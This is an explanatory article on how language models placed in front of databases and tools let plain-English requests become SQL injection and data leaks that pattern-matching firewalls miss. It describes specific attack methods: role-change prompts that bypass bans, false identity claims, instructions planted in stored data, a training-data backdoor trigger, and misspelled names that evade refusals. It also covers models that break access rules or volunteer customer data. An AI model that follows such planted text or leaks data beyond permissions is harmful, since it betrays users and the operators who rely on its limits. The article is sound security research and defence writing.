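# Language models that turn plain text into attacks that pattern-matching filters miss

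## Pattern-matching filters and what changes when a model sits behind them

A web application is a program that people use through a browser. Its backend is the database, internal service or command-line program that carries out their requests. Many organisations have recently put a large language model between the user interface and the backend so that customers can type questions in plain English. The model, called a mediating model, then writes a database query, program code or a tool call (a structured request that the application carries out, such as fetching a page).

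Most security filters in front of a backend compare incoming text with patterns from known attacks and block whatever matches. When a language model sits between the filter and the backend, the filter checks the user's text before the model transforms it, so an ordinary sentence can pass the check and reach the backend as a harmful query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe the model as a layer that transforms text on its way to a sink, meaning a component that executes or interprets the text it receives, such as a database engine or a browser. In their analysis, the model usually creates no new flaw in the sink but gives attackers another way to reach an existing one.

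### How a signature-based control works

Security engineers call a pattern-matching filter a signature-based control, where a signature is the pattern of a known attack. A web application firewall (WAF) is a signature-based control that guards websites by inspecting each request before the application receives it. Many WAFs take their rules from the OWASP CRS, a free and open-source collection. Its *CRS Documentation* describes it as one part of a layered defence. In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) counted 319 rules in CRS version 4.0.0, 62 of which deal with attacks on databases. Each rule is a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of character strings.

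Plain matching would be easy to dodge because the same text can arrive in capitals, with extra spaces or in a web encoding. The firewall therefore normalises the input, rewriting it into a standard form before comparing anything. One CRS rule, reproduced by the security company LevelBlue, fires when two particular database keywords appear within a hundred characters of each other. Before checking for them, the firewall undoes two kinds of web encoding, puts everything in lower case, replaces comments and squeezes runs of spaces. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers about thirty such steps in its own firewall, and the customer chooses which ones apply and in what order. In ModSecurity, the open-source firewall for which the CRS was originally meant, the steps work on a copy, as Packt's *Transformation functions* explains, and the application still gets the original request. So the firewall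 matches its rules against a prediction of how the application will read the text.

A request can match a rule and still get through. In the scheme described in OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each rule has a weight of 5, 4, 3 or 2, depending on its severity. The firewall adds up the weights of all the rules that match and blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default. At that threshold, one critical match blocks a request, but two matches at the lowest weight total only 4 and do not.

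The administrator also decides how many rules to switch on. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels, each containing all the rules of the one below. Level 1 rarely raises a false alarm. Level 4 catches almost every possible attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic, and the administrator may need many weeks to write the exceptions that make it usable. No setting avoids this trade-off, because database keywords like "select", "union" and "drop" are also ordinary English words. Floris and colleagues found that the hand-set weights strike a poor balance, and that weights learned from data could raise detection by up to 30% with very few false alarms.

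Branco, Cogo and Medeiros (2026), in *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System for Classifying Web Injection*, ran an automated attack tool against a practice website behind ModSecurity with the CRS at level 1, the default and least strict setting. The tool sent 901 malicious database inputs, and the firewall missed 109 of them, a detection rate of 87.9%. The test covered only one tool and one site, and a stricter setting would probably catch more attacks but also block more legitimate requests.

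### SQL injection and its cure

Those 901 inputs were attempts at SQL injection. Applications use SQL to communicate with most databases, and an SQL query is text that mixes commands with values. Injection becomes possible when a programmer builds the query by appending the user's input to a fixed beginning. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from the Austrian computer emergency team CERT.at, gives the harmless example of a restaurant named Fred's Pizza. SQL marks the end of a text value with a single quotation mark, so the apostrophe ends the value after "Fred" and the database tries to read the rest as part of the command. An honest customer gets an error message, but an attacker can add SQL code after the apostrophe, and it becomes part of the command.

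Programmers have had a cure for two decades. In a parameterised query the developer writes the whole command in advance, with a placeholder where the value will go, and hands over the value separately. The database then always distinguishes code from data, whatever the user types, as OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains. Fred's Pizza becomes a string of twelve characters, one of which happens to be an apostrophe. The MySQL database has supported this since 2004. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) recommends it as the way to eliminate the whole class of flaw, and describes the cleaning of user input as brittle and often bypassed. (The two agencies issued the alert because vendors were still shipping the flaw. Attackers had just used it in a file-transfer product and hit thousands of organisations.)

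A firewall can only reduce the problem, because it has to detect an attack to stop it. A parameterised query doesn't need to detect attacks because it keeps values from being treated as commands, so it works equally well against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. CERT.at describes the firewall as a "band-aid or second line of defence", which seems fair.

### One harmless request in two applications

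Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, built a small job-market website to study prompt-to-SQL injection, in which text given to a model leads it to write a harmful database query. One everyday use of the site, finding the five best-paid jobs in London, shows what the model changes.

On a conventional site, the user would type the city into a box. The firewall would normalise "London", find no match and let it through. The application would then send the database a parameterised query that a programmer had already written, along with the value "London". Whatever the user types, the database only compares it with the location column.

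On the site that Pedro and colleagues built, the user asks a chatbot. A firewall in front of it would inspect an ordinary English question and find nothing there either. LangChain, a software library that connects models to other programs, then takes three steps:

1. It places the question at the end of a longer prompt, which describes the database's tables and tells the model to write a query. The model does so.
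2. LangChain takes the query out of the model's reply and runs it on the database.
3. It adds the resulting rows to the prompt and calls the model again for an answer in English. The user learns that a product manager's job at 120,000 tops the list.

| | Text the firewall inspects | What the database receives |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional site | `London` | `SELECT title, salary, location FROM job_postings WHERE location = ? ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 5`, and separately the value `London` |
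| Site with a mediating model | `What are the 5 highest paying jobs in London?` | `SELECT title, salary, location FROM job_postings WHERE location = 'London' ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 5` |

(The second query leaves out a short alias that the model used for the job table.)

Both databases do practically the same work, but on the conventional site a programmer fixed the command before any user arrived. On the chatbot site, the query was created only after the question came in, and the user's words determined its structure as well as its values. Parameterised queries protect a fixed command from values that arrive later, so they don't help when there is no fixed command. The firewall can't inspect the query either, because it sits between the browser and the application, while the query travels from the application to the database. The CRS also includes rules for outgoing responses, but those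 don't check the query.

### Why a verdict on x guarantees nothing about M(x)

Let x be the text that the user sends and F(x) the filter's verdict, pass or block. A conventional application turns x into a command by some fixed procedure T, and the sink executes T(x). If the programmer concatenates x into the command without escaping it, T(x) contains x unchanged. Any harmful characters that the user contributed to the command must then also be in x, though possibly in an encoded form that normalisation can undo. Testing x is therefore a rough but sensible way to test T(x), which is why firewalls catch as much as they do.

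With a mediating model M in place, the sink executes M(x). The filter still tests x. For F(x) = pass to guarantee safety, M would have to produce a harmless output for every x that the filter lets through, and nothing in a list of character patterns ensures that. The London question and the London query have only the city and the number 5 in common. In the published cases M transforms text in one of three ways:

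- **Paraphrase.** The user describes the wanted result in everyday words, and the model expresses it in SQL or as a request to another service. The keywords that a rule would match appear only in the output.
- **Decoding.** The user supplies an encoded string and the model writes out the plain version, which a browser or another sink then interprets. A firewall can decode too, but only by the steps that its administrator chose beforehand.
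- **Code generation.** The user sets a task, and the model writes a program or system command to carry it out.

A firewall moved to inspect M(x) would still struggle if it relied on signatures alone. The London query, for example, consists largely of SQL keywords, as every legitimate query does, so a rule that treats SQL as suspicious would block them all. A query for job adverts can also have the same grammar as one for other people's telephone numbers. The second is harmful because of who asked for it, which the text of the query doesn't show.

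These arguments concern what a filter can guarantee. Only experiments can establish how often a model will write something harmful. A firewall is still useful, since raw SQL typed into the chat box can trigger its usual rules and the rest of the website needs protecting as before. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) go further and claim that attacks combining prompts with classic web exploits systematically evade controls built for predictable patterns. They also concede that few studies have measured how often such attacks succeed in real-world use, and their employer, Preamble, holds a patent on defences. The weaker claim that a pass from the filter is no evidence that the model's output is safe is much better supported.

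### The precedent of 1998

Long before language models, attacks could get past filters that interpreted input differently from the machines they protected. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examined network intrusion detection systems, which search copies of network traffic for attack signatures. Traffic travels in packets that the receiving machine reassembles. The detection system has to reassemble its copies too, and may do it differently. If it accepts a packet that the receiving machine discards, an attacker can use the extra material to break up the signature, which the paper calls insertion. In the opposite case, called evasion, the receiving machine accepts a packet that the detection system discards, so part of the attack is never inspected.

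Some of the mismatches were bugs in the monitors, but for others no single way of handling the data was correct for every system. When two fragments of a packet overlapped, Windows NT always kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems kept the newer data in some positions. Without information about which system it was guarding, a monitor could not determine what that system had received. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products, and all four were vulnerable to every class of attack in the paper.

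The 1998 problem closely resembles the one with F(x) and M(x), but it was milder in two respects. First, it had a remedy in principle. Ptacek and Newsham called a case ambiguous when the monitor needed a second source of information to settle it, and an administrator could write that information down (the operating system of each machine, the layout of the network). The corresponding information about a mediating model is what it will write in reply to x, and the only general way to find that out is to run it. Second, the 1998 attack was present in the traffic, so a monitor that assembled the packets correctly could have matched the signature. When a model paraphrases, x contains no hidden signature to recover.

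### Open-ended input and varying output

Firewall rules have always relied on attacks taking a narrow range of forms. SQL has a fixed grammar, a limited set of keywords and a few telling punctuation marks. Text meant for a model behind the filter has no such limits, and a chatbot that accepted only a narrow range of sentences would defeat its purpose. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* notes that attackers are no longer confined to the commands of a programming language. CERT.at observes that software can easily spot SQL or Python and make it inert, whereas almost any English text might be an instruction to a model. Blocklisting known bad phrases does little, because an attacker can always reword them.

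CERT.at goes further, concluding that screening text for hostile instructions would take a second language model and that even this would not work. The first claim follows reasonably well from the lack of a formal grammar for such instructions. The second is a prediction about filters that judge meaning, and only measurements of how well they work can settle it.

A model's output can also vary when the input stays the same, because the model picks its words by probability. A conventional application gives the same command for the same input, so a tester needs to check each case only once unless the code changes. Pedro and colleagues saw slight differences between runs even with their model's randomness setting at zero, so they repeated each attack 30 times. Strictly speaking, M(x) is therefore a range of possible outputs, and one harmless result is little evidence that the next will be harmless.

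### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Besides x, a mediating model's prompt usually contains the developer's instructions, p, and often some content, c, that the application has fetched from a database, document or web page. The sink therefore receives M(p, c, x). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it, and does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Prompts have no counterpart to the placeholder in a parameterised query, and he thinks they may never have one. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program that outsiders can lead into using its own authority on their behalf.

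Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types that text, so it arrives in x. In indirect prompt injection, the model reads it in stored or retrieved content, so it arrives in c. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit Perez and Ribeiro with first demonstrating direct injection, and Greshake and colleagues with extending it to the indirect kind. Preamble claims to have discovered prompt injection in May 2022. Some attacks on a mediating model don't need prompt injection. If the developer never told the model to refuse a certain query, an attacker can request it without making the model depart from its instructions.

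David C's example of indirect prompt injection is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it. Cloudflare describes a real case in which a man added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. Recruiters then sent him automated emails containing flan recipes.

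Indirect attacks are harder for a firewall to catch than direct ones. The person who sends x may be a recruiter asking an innocent question, in which case F(x) = pass is correct. The hostile sentence entered the system earlier, perhaps weeks before, as ordinary prose in a CV, so a firewall inspecting it then would have found no SQL.

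## Questions turned into database queries: the prompt-to-SQL experiments

Text-to-SQL, the automatic translation of ordinary questions into database queries, is decades older than large language models. Companies were already selling it when ChatGPT was a few months old. *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested six such products, including ChatGPT. Most of its attacks put SQL code inside a question. Pedro and colleagues went further in their job-market experiments, getting harmful queries from plain English.

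### Six commercial products

Peng and colleagues spent most of their effort on Baidu-UNIT, a Chinese platform for building automated dialogues, with clients in banking and civil aviation. A client uploads a table of business facts, and the platform answers customers' questions about it by writing and running SQL. As precautions, Baidu had made the database read-only, and the platform withheld answers that contained details of the database itself and seemed to strip characters typical of SQL injection from each question.

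It did not clean the values in the uploaded table, however. The researchers uploaded a small table of Harry Potter wizards with SQL code in one cell and then asked about that cell. The model copied the code into its query, and the database ran it. The platform still withheld the direct result, but its reply depended on whether a guess built into the code was right. The researchers guessed repeatedly until they had the database user's name, a private IP address, the name of the database and its software version. In another test they tried to overload the server, and one node stopped working while the rest of the cluster kept running.

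Peng and colleagues did not try to read customers' data, so it remains unknown whether they could have. The database's name suggested that Baidu kept the service in a sandbox, which would have limited the damage. Baidu's security team nevertheless rated every reported flaw "Highly Dangerous". Most of the six vendors have since dealt with the problems.

The other five products (ChatGPT, AI2SQL, AIHelperBot, Text2SQL and ToolSKE) wrote queries without running them, so the researchers ran the output on their own database. Each product produced queries that disclosed database details, deleted an administrative database or tied up the server. Here too the question usually already contained the SQL and the model passed it on with few changes, so a signature-based control in front of these products would have had SQL to match.

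Two of the results are harder to square with pattern matching. When the researchers gave AI2SQL a fragment that was not valid SQL, it wrote a query containing a condition that is always true, a stock ingredient of SQL injection. Neither the question nor the table contained that condition, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had picked it up in training. (The query had a syntax error, so it was a curiosity more than an attack.)

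The researchers also planted a backdoor in four open-source models. They trained the models on a standard set of 7,000 questions plus 420 extra examples that matched sentences from a Harry Potter spell with harmful queries. The spell produced the planted query in all 60 tests of each model. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, so a buyer would have had little reason to suspect anything. Because the trigger contained no SQL, a firewall would have let it through. But the attacker has to control the training data, so a model's supplier could carry out this attack and a normal user could not.

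### The job-market site and its attacker

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, the 2025 conference version of the job-market study, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues assume that the attacker is a visitor who can act only through a browser. The visitor can type into the chatbot or fill in the site's forms, for example to post a job advert, but doesn't know the source code or the table names. The visitor wants to read private information or change records without permission.

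Such a visitor can attack the site through the prompt that LangChain builds. The default prompt starts with instructions to act as an expert in PostgreSQL, the site's database software, followed by four fields for the question, query, result and answer. LangChain stops the model after it writes the query, because the model would otherwise invent a result. LangChain then copies the real rows from the database into the result field and sends the prompt back to the model for the answer.

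The default prompt has instructions for writing good SQL, such as requesting only the necessary columns and using only the listed tables, but none about what a particular user may see. Rows from the database also go into the same prompt as the instructions, so text stored by one user can influence the answer another user gets.

This version, which LangChain calls an SQL chain, runs one query per question. An SQL agent can run several, so it can handle more complicated questions. In both versions the chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so nothing would have stopped a harmful query once the model had written it. The results below apply to sites that give their chatbots the same access.

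### Seven attacks

The researchers used GPT-3.5 and ran each attack 20 times. The 2023 preprint by Pedro and colleagues reports 30 runs and the same success rates. The attacker first needs the names of tables and columns, and LangChain had no safeguard to stop the model from revealing them. The first three attacks in the table used LangChain's default prompt. For the other four, the researchers had added restrictions.

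| Attack | What went in | What the model and database did | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a table | An SQL command typed into the chat | The model passed it on and the database deleted the table of users | 100% | 100% |
| Changing a record | A plain-English request | The model wrote an update and the database changed another user's details | 100% | 100% |
| Copying out a table | A plain-English request | The model wrote a query that returned every user's contact details | 100% | 100% |
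| Bypassing a ban on changes | A request that gave the model a different role | The database deleted the table of users | 100% | 100% |
| Bypassing a ban on reading others' data | A false claim to be another user | The database returned that user's email address | 100% | 100% |
| Answer manipulation | Text in a job advert | The model ran a normal query, then told other users that there were no jobs | 100% | 60% |
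| Multi-step injection | Instructions stored in the database | The agent changed a victim's email address, then answered the victim's question as usual | Not applicable | 100% |

A firewall would probably have caught the first attack, since the input was raw SQL. The next two are the clearest examples of the problem with putting a filter in front of a model that writes the SQL. In both, the model turned an ordinary sentence into a harmful query without prompt injection.

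Answer manipulation differed from the other attacks because the query was harmless and the database handled it correctly. The attack succeeded afterwards, when the model read the planted advert and treated it as the answer. Inspecting the SQL could not have detected this, and the attack hardly counts as a prompt-to-SQL injection. When it failed with the agent, the model either left the planted advert out of its answer or listed it alongside the real ones.

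Multi-step injection is the most serious of the seven attacks. The victim is a user who has asked the agent an innocent question. Once the attacker's email address is on the victim's account, the attacker can take it over with a password reset. The second query lets the agent answer normally, so the victim has no reason to suspect anything.

Pedro and colleagues tried many prompts, adjusted them in response to the chatbot's replies, and then measured success rates for the ones that worked. A rate of 100% therefore means that a successful prompt keeps working, not that an attacker's first attempt will succeed. Even that rate is approximate, since 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 86%. For a later experiment, they assembled 361 attack prompts against the same site, of which 75 worked, or about one in five. That would still be enough to attack a public chatbot that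 allows unlimited attempts.

### Why rules in the prompt failed

The obvious fix is to tell the model what it must not do. To prevent changes to the database, the researchers added an instruction that forbade any SQL that modifies it. A direct request to ignore the instructions and delete the table failed, but a request that also gave the model a new role without such limits succeeded every time.

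The ban on reading other people's data was more carefully designed. The researchers instructed the model to return results only for the user who was asking, and altered LangChain to insert that user's ID from the login system into the prompt. This stopped some attacks, but not those in which the user claimed to be someone else. The ID was reliable, but in the prompt it was just text that the user's message contradicted. The model had no way to check which was true, and the database would accept a query about either person.

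Any rule written into the prompt has the same weakness, because the model enforces no boundary between the developer's instructions and a user's text. Adding examples or stricter wording will probably block more attacks. But Pedro and colleagues know of no way to write a prompt that is provably safe against every input, and an attacker needs only one input that works. The rules must also hold when the database later returns text the developer has never seen.

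Tools designed for conventional SQL injection don't solve this problem. They generally rely on a template, a fixed query that a programmer wrote with gaps for the user's values. Once the application has filled the gaps, the tool can check whether a value has altered the command around it, for example by adding a condition. On the job-market site, the model writes the whole query, so the tool has no template to compare it with. If the query copies out everyone's phone number but is complete and grammatical, the tool finds nothing to flag. For that reason, Pedro and colleagues set these tools aside and instead proposed checks on the finished query and a second model as a guard.

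### Other models and real applications

Pedro and colleagues repeated the restricted attacks on seven models. Two of them, Guanaco and Tulu, made too many mistakes to run an agent. On the other five (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna), the bypasses and answer manipulation worked with both the chain and the agent. Multi-step injection worked fully on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the victim's email address changed, but the model then either mentioned this in its answer or repeated the update endlessly. The researchers attributed this to difficulty following complicated instructions and saw no sign that the models had detected an attack.

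GPT-4 was the most resistant model, and attacks on it needed more elaborate prompts. The size of the difference is unclear because the comparison records only whether each attack could work on each model, not how often it did.

The attacks also worked on LlamaIndex, LangChain's main competitor, whose text-to-SQL code is very similar. A search of GitHub found 559 projects that used LangChain's chain and 454 that used its agent. The researchers chose five open-source applications, installed them on their own machines and hired two security analysts to attack them. Each analyst practised on the job-market site, then had up to three hours per application.

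None of the five applications had a rule against reading other people's data, so the attack that bypasses such a rule did not apply. After the other inapplicable combinations of application, model and attack were excluded, 23 remained, and the analysts succeeded in 22. The one failure was a multi-step injection with GPT-3.5, in an application that sometimes crashed for unrelated reasons.

Some attacks could not work on certain applications because of how those applications were coded. The code of dataherald rejects any query that would change the database, which ruled out both the bypass of the ban on changes and multi-step injection. Na2SQL runs exactly one query per question, which also ruled out multi-step injection. Ordinary code blocked whole types of attack in these applications, which no instruction to a model did anywhere in the study. Both applications were still open to answer manipulation.

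The researchers also tried to automate the analysts' work. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on their collection of attack prompts and reworded versions of them, then let it make up to 40 attempts at each of the 23 combinations. It succeeded in 11 of them. The tool, which had a limited range of attacks to draw on, succeeded in 9 of 11 cases against GPT-3.5 but only 2 of 12 against GPT-4. The human analysts succeeded in all 12 of the GPT-4 cases.

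### How far the results have aged

All these models date from 2023, and developers have since trained their successors to resist prompt injection. In August 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reported that techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues failed on the newer models in their study. Simple instructions to ignore earlier rules no longer worked reliably. This is good evidence that the 2023 success rates are out of date, at least for the restricted attacks.

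It is weaker evidence that the problem has gone away, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian were studying how a chatbot can make a server fetch internal web addresses and ran no SQL experiments. They also did not try to improve the prompts that failed, whereas Pedro and colleagues adjusted theirs until they worked. The GPT-4 results show how much such adjustments can matter. A model that resists prompt injection may still write a query that copies out a table of users if nobody has told it which users may see what, since the same request would be proper from an administrator. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian warn against treating a model's refusals as a security guarantee, because refusals depend on the model, the provider and the wording of the attack.

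More direct measurements from 2026 had mixed results. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a model analyses a company's data by running SQL and Python. In one attack, an outsider plants SQL in stored data, and the agent later reads it and includes it in its own query. The researchers tried 25 versions of this attack on DB-GPT, an open-source agent, with four models. It succeeded in 48% of cases with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply.

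GPT-5.2 was also in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's study, where none of their attacks got past it. The applications and attacks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a model's record in one application is weak evidence of how it will do in another. The planted text in this attack was SQL, so a signature-based control might have caught it on the way into the database, but it wouldn't have helped later, when the analyst asked an ordinary question.

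Wang and colleagues also planted false claims about access rights in stored data, a method similar to the 2023 trick of claiming to be another user. This worked much less often. It never succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded in 4% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash, 16% with GPT-5.2 and 24% with DeepSeek V3.2. Two commercial services, Databricks and Google's BigQuery, blocked it completely in tests in May 2026. Planted SQL also failed every time against Databricks, but it succeeded in 24% of cases against BigQuery. The Databricks agent often cited a policy when it refused, but outsiders can't tell how much of the protection came from the model and how much from the controls around it.

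In an attack derived from answer manipulation, an uploaded document contains a false rule for calculating a figure. This attack succeeded in 80% of cases on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. When it works, the system reports roughly the number the attacker wanted, and again the SQL need not contain anything suspicious.

Models break access rules even when nobody is attacking them. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added plausible job roles to three standard sets of text-to-SQL questions. Each role could use only certain columns for certain operations. The prompt listed the role's permissions, and the model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table gives the share of all requests in which the model broke the rules.

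| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B, a specialised SQL model | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The three sets run from easiest to hardest, and violations also rose with the number of tables a query had to combine. Fei and colleagues count some cases as violations even though nothing leaked, because the model should have refused but instead answered a different question using only permitted columns. These made up about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on the BIRD questions. Nearly all the rest were attempts to read columns that the prompt had explicitly prohibited.

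Fei and colleagues tested five models with the forbidden columns hidden from them. Violation rates fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for four of the models, but rose from 12.7% to 26.8% for GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the five. GPT-5-mini guessed the names of real columns that had been hidden, and it more often gave a substitute answer when it should have refused. Extra training on examples of refusal cut one model's violations on Spider from about 50% to 6%, but the model then wrongly refused a fifth of all requests.

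Newer models have already overtaken the ones in these tests and may well do better. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a November 2026 survey, still lists the threat, warning of both harmful queries generated from plain language and instructions hidden in database records. Fei and colleagues advise choosing a model that follows access rules well and having the database enforce them anyway.

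## Public chatbots in front of existing systems: three field reports

Pedro and colleagues attacked a website they had built and five applications they ran on their own machines. Live services are harder to study because their owners seldom want outsiders to read about the flaws. Some security testers have published accounts anyway, including one about a work-order service, one about a shop's order chatbot and one about a large retailer's shopping assistant. In all three, a model passed requests from outside users to an existing system.

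### A work-order service with a hidden model

The security company Synack has a network of about 1,500 outside hackers who test its clients' systems. *Tricking AI to Enable SQL Injection Attacks*, by one of these hackers, Mohamed, describes a client's service for looking up work orders, which are records of jobs such as repairs. The service had no chatbot. A script on the client's website listed the addresses from which the site fetched its data, and one of them accepted three values and returned records, with no sign of a language model.

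Mohamed mentions no firewall. The only control in the account is a security error returned for simple SQL injection attempts. Mohamed attributes the error to the model, though a separate filter could have produced it.

The first sign of a flaw was a long-known one, an SQL error caused by a single quotation mark, such as the apostrophe in Fred's Pizza. Mohamed then ran SQLmap, a free program that automatically tries known injection techniques. It confirmed the flaw but extracted nothing, not even the database's version.

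Testing by hand was just as confusing, because repeating the same request could produce an SQL error, ordinary data or a complaint about the data format. Commands telling the database to pause worked only some of the time. After about eight hours, the reply to a very long input showed Mohamed that a model was interpreting the submitted values and turning them into a query, with a different result each time. Mohamed compares this to pressing "regenerate response" in ChatGPT.

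The model's inconsistency probably explains why SQLmap failed. When a database doesn't show its contents directly, a tool like SQLmap changes one detail of a request and infers the data from changes in the reply or its timing. This works only if identical requests get identical replies, so the inconsistency gave the service some accidental protection against automated tools. It could also lead a defender to dismiss a real flaw as a glitch, and Mohamed did at first take it for a programming error.

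Once the model's role was clear, Mohamed could describe in words what the query should contain. An error message indicated that the model had put a requested value into the matching condition of its query. The model refused queries that contained the correct name of a built-in catalogue of the database's contents. When Mohamed altered the name, the model corrected the spelling and used it.

This correction resembles decoding but follows no fixed rule, and nobody can list in advance every misspelling a model will recognise. A signature for the correct name would have missed the misspelled input, and the database would still have received the correct name. The refusals had the same weakness because they depended on a form of the name that the attacker didn't have to use.

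The database ran the resulting queries, but the service never displayed the hidden data, so Mohamed made the reply contain one of two known work orders, depending on whether a guess about the database was right. (Peng and colleagues had extracted Baidu's database details by a similar guessing method.) The published demonstration recovers one letter of "mysql", the name of a database that comes with every installation of MySQL, which is enough to demonstrate the method. Mohamed also reports copying the entire database, but the only evidence for this is Mohamed's own account.

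A second Synack tester ran into the same inconsistency. Synack's *Hidden Database Access in Your AI Stack* describes a chatbot whose filter judged whether a request seemed malicious. Some requests worked once and then failed when the tester repeated them exactly. Eventually the tester got past the filter with a request that combined a normal business question with one about the database, and the chatbot returned the structure of a table. The tester says the request contained no SQL, although the version in the post includes a short SQL command. The tester disclosed no customer records, and attempts to run system commands timed out.

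Mohamed's post is undated, but it probably appeared between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the model it describes probably dates from 2025 or earlier. Synack numbers the posts on its website, and this post's number falls between those of Pandya's *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* (2024), which the Cloud Security Alliance republished on 27 June 2024, and Thatcher's *How Synack's Autonomous AI Agent Identifies and Exploits a SQL Injection Vulnerability* (2025), dated 22 December 2025.

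### An order chatbot without ownership checks

In November 2025 Sumit Shah described on Medium a chatbot that gave out other customers' details. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell the case as a documented example of an old web flaw in a new setting. The chatbot answered questions about orders. When a customer mentioned an order number, made up of fixed letters followed by six digits, the model extracted it and passed it to a function that fetched the order from the database.

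The system didn't check whether the person asking had logged in or owned the order, and it didn't limit how many orders one person could look up.

Shah asked for the contact details on an order. The model extracted the order number correctly, the database returned the matching record, and the chatbot replied with another customer's email address. Further questions produced street addresses, and a single message could obtain the shipping details of several orders. The six digits allow at most a million order numbers for each set of letters, so an attacker could try them all. Shah refers to thousands of customer records in the post's title, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give no count.

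Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. The application accepts an identifier from the user and fetches the corresponding record without checking whether the user may see it. Only an ownership check in the backend could have stopped the attack. No signature could have caught it, because a customer asking about their own parcel would send the same kind of sentence with the same kind of number. Moving the filter behind the model wouldn't have helped either, since the query was also well formed. A parameterised query would still have fetched the wrong person's order.

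Shah's title calls the attack a combination of this flaw and prompt injection. The prompt injection label is doubtful, because the retelling mentions no instruction to keep order details private. The only hint of one is that Shah's request used a slightly roundabout expression for an email address, perhaps because the chatbot had refused a plainer one. If so, the developer had relied on the model to enforce a rule that the backend should have enforced.

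An advisory from the security company Tenable (2026) gives Shah's account good independent support. It concerns Chat AI, a chatbot by Yuma AI that several online shops have built into their websites. Anyone could see a customer's purchases and shipping address without logging in, by supplying an order number or the customer's email address. The email option is worse in one way, because an attacker who already knows somebody's email address doesn't have to guess anything. The advisory lists no known solution.

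The same flaw turned up that month in software without a language model. OneClick Chat to Order is an add-on for online shops that takes orders through WhatsApp. SentinelOne explains that a visitor could see another customer's order by changing the order number in the address of the thank-you page. The flaw was disclosed on 21 November 2025 and affects every version up to 1.0.8 (GCVE, 2025).

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that a chatbot makes such a flaw easier to exploit. That is true for someone who has never edited a web address, but a chatbot makes little difference to an attacker with a script. It may matter more to the defenders, because a run of consecutive order numbers stands out in a log of web addresses but is scattered through ordinary sentences in a chat log. The calls to the lookup function would still show the pattern if somebody records them.

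Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes a client's public chatbot that withstood every attempt to push it past its limits, then offered, without being asked, to fetch the first hundred entries of a table. The tester accepted and received a hundred rows of highly sensitive customer data. The client took the chatbot offline the same day.

### A retailer's shopping assistant

Rein Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, reported in July 2026 that its researchers had found a five-stage chain of flaws in a major retailer's shopping assistant. It withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons. Rein is the only source for the technical claims in SecurityInfoWatch's 21 July article, *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, which includes no comment from the retailer.

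The assistant helped shoppers find and compare products and listed the outside websites its answers drew on. Requests from the mobile app went first to the retailer's own backend and then to a cloud provider's AI search service, which retrieved text for the model. The researchers ran the app on a simulated Android phone and decrypted its traffic.

The main control was apparently a filter that kept conversations to shopping. It was stricter in the chat window than in the app's ordinary search field, and Rein says that text entered in the search field could bypass it. The five stages were as follows:

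1. Through the product comparison feature, the researchers used indirect prompt injection to make the assistant retrieve outside content that they controlled.
2. They compared how the app handled chat messages and searches, and chose the search field as their main way in.
3. They got the assistant to disclose part of its internal prompt and details of its tools.
4. They built an input that, they say, ran code of their own in the agent's backend environment.
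5. They found keys for Google Maps in the app's decrypted traffic.

The last stage doesn't depend on the others, so "chain" is a loose description. Anyone who decrypts the app's traffic on their own phone can read the keys without sending the model anything. Mobile apps often carry such keys, and the keys' owner can restrict what each one can be used for. SecurityInfoWatch doesn't report whether the retailer had restricted these.

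The researchers' most serious claim, that they ran code in the backend, is also the least documented. They may have controlled one of the retailer's servers, or only used an isolated environment where the agent was supposed to run small programs. The article doesn't specify which, or how they confirmed that their code had run. A reply from the assistant would be poor evidence, since a model can generate output for a command that never ran. A connection from the server to one of the researchers' machines would be much better evidence.

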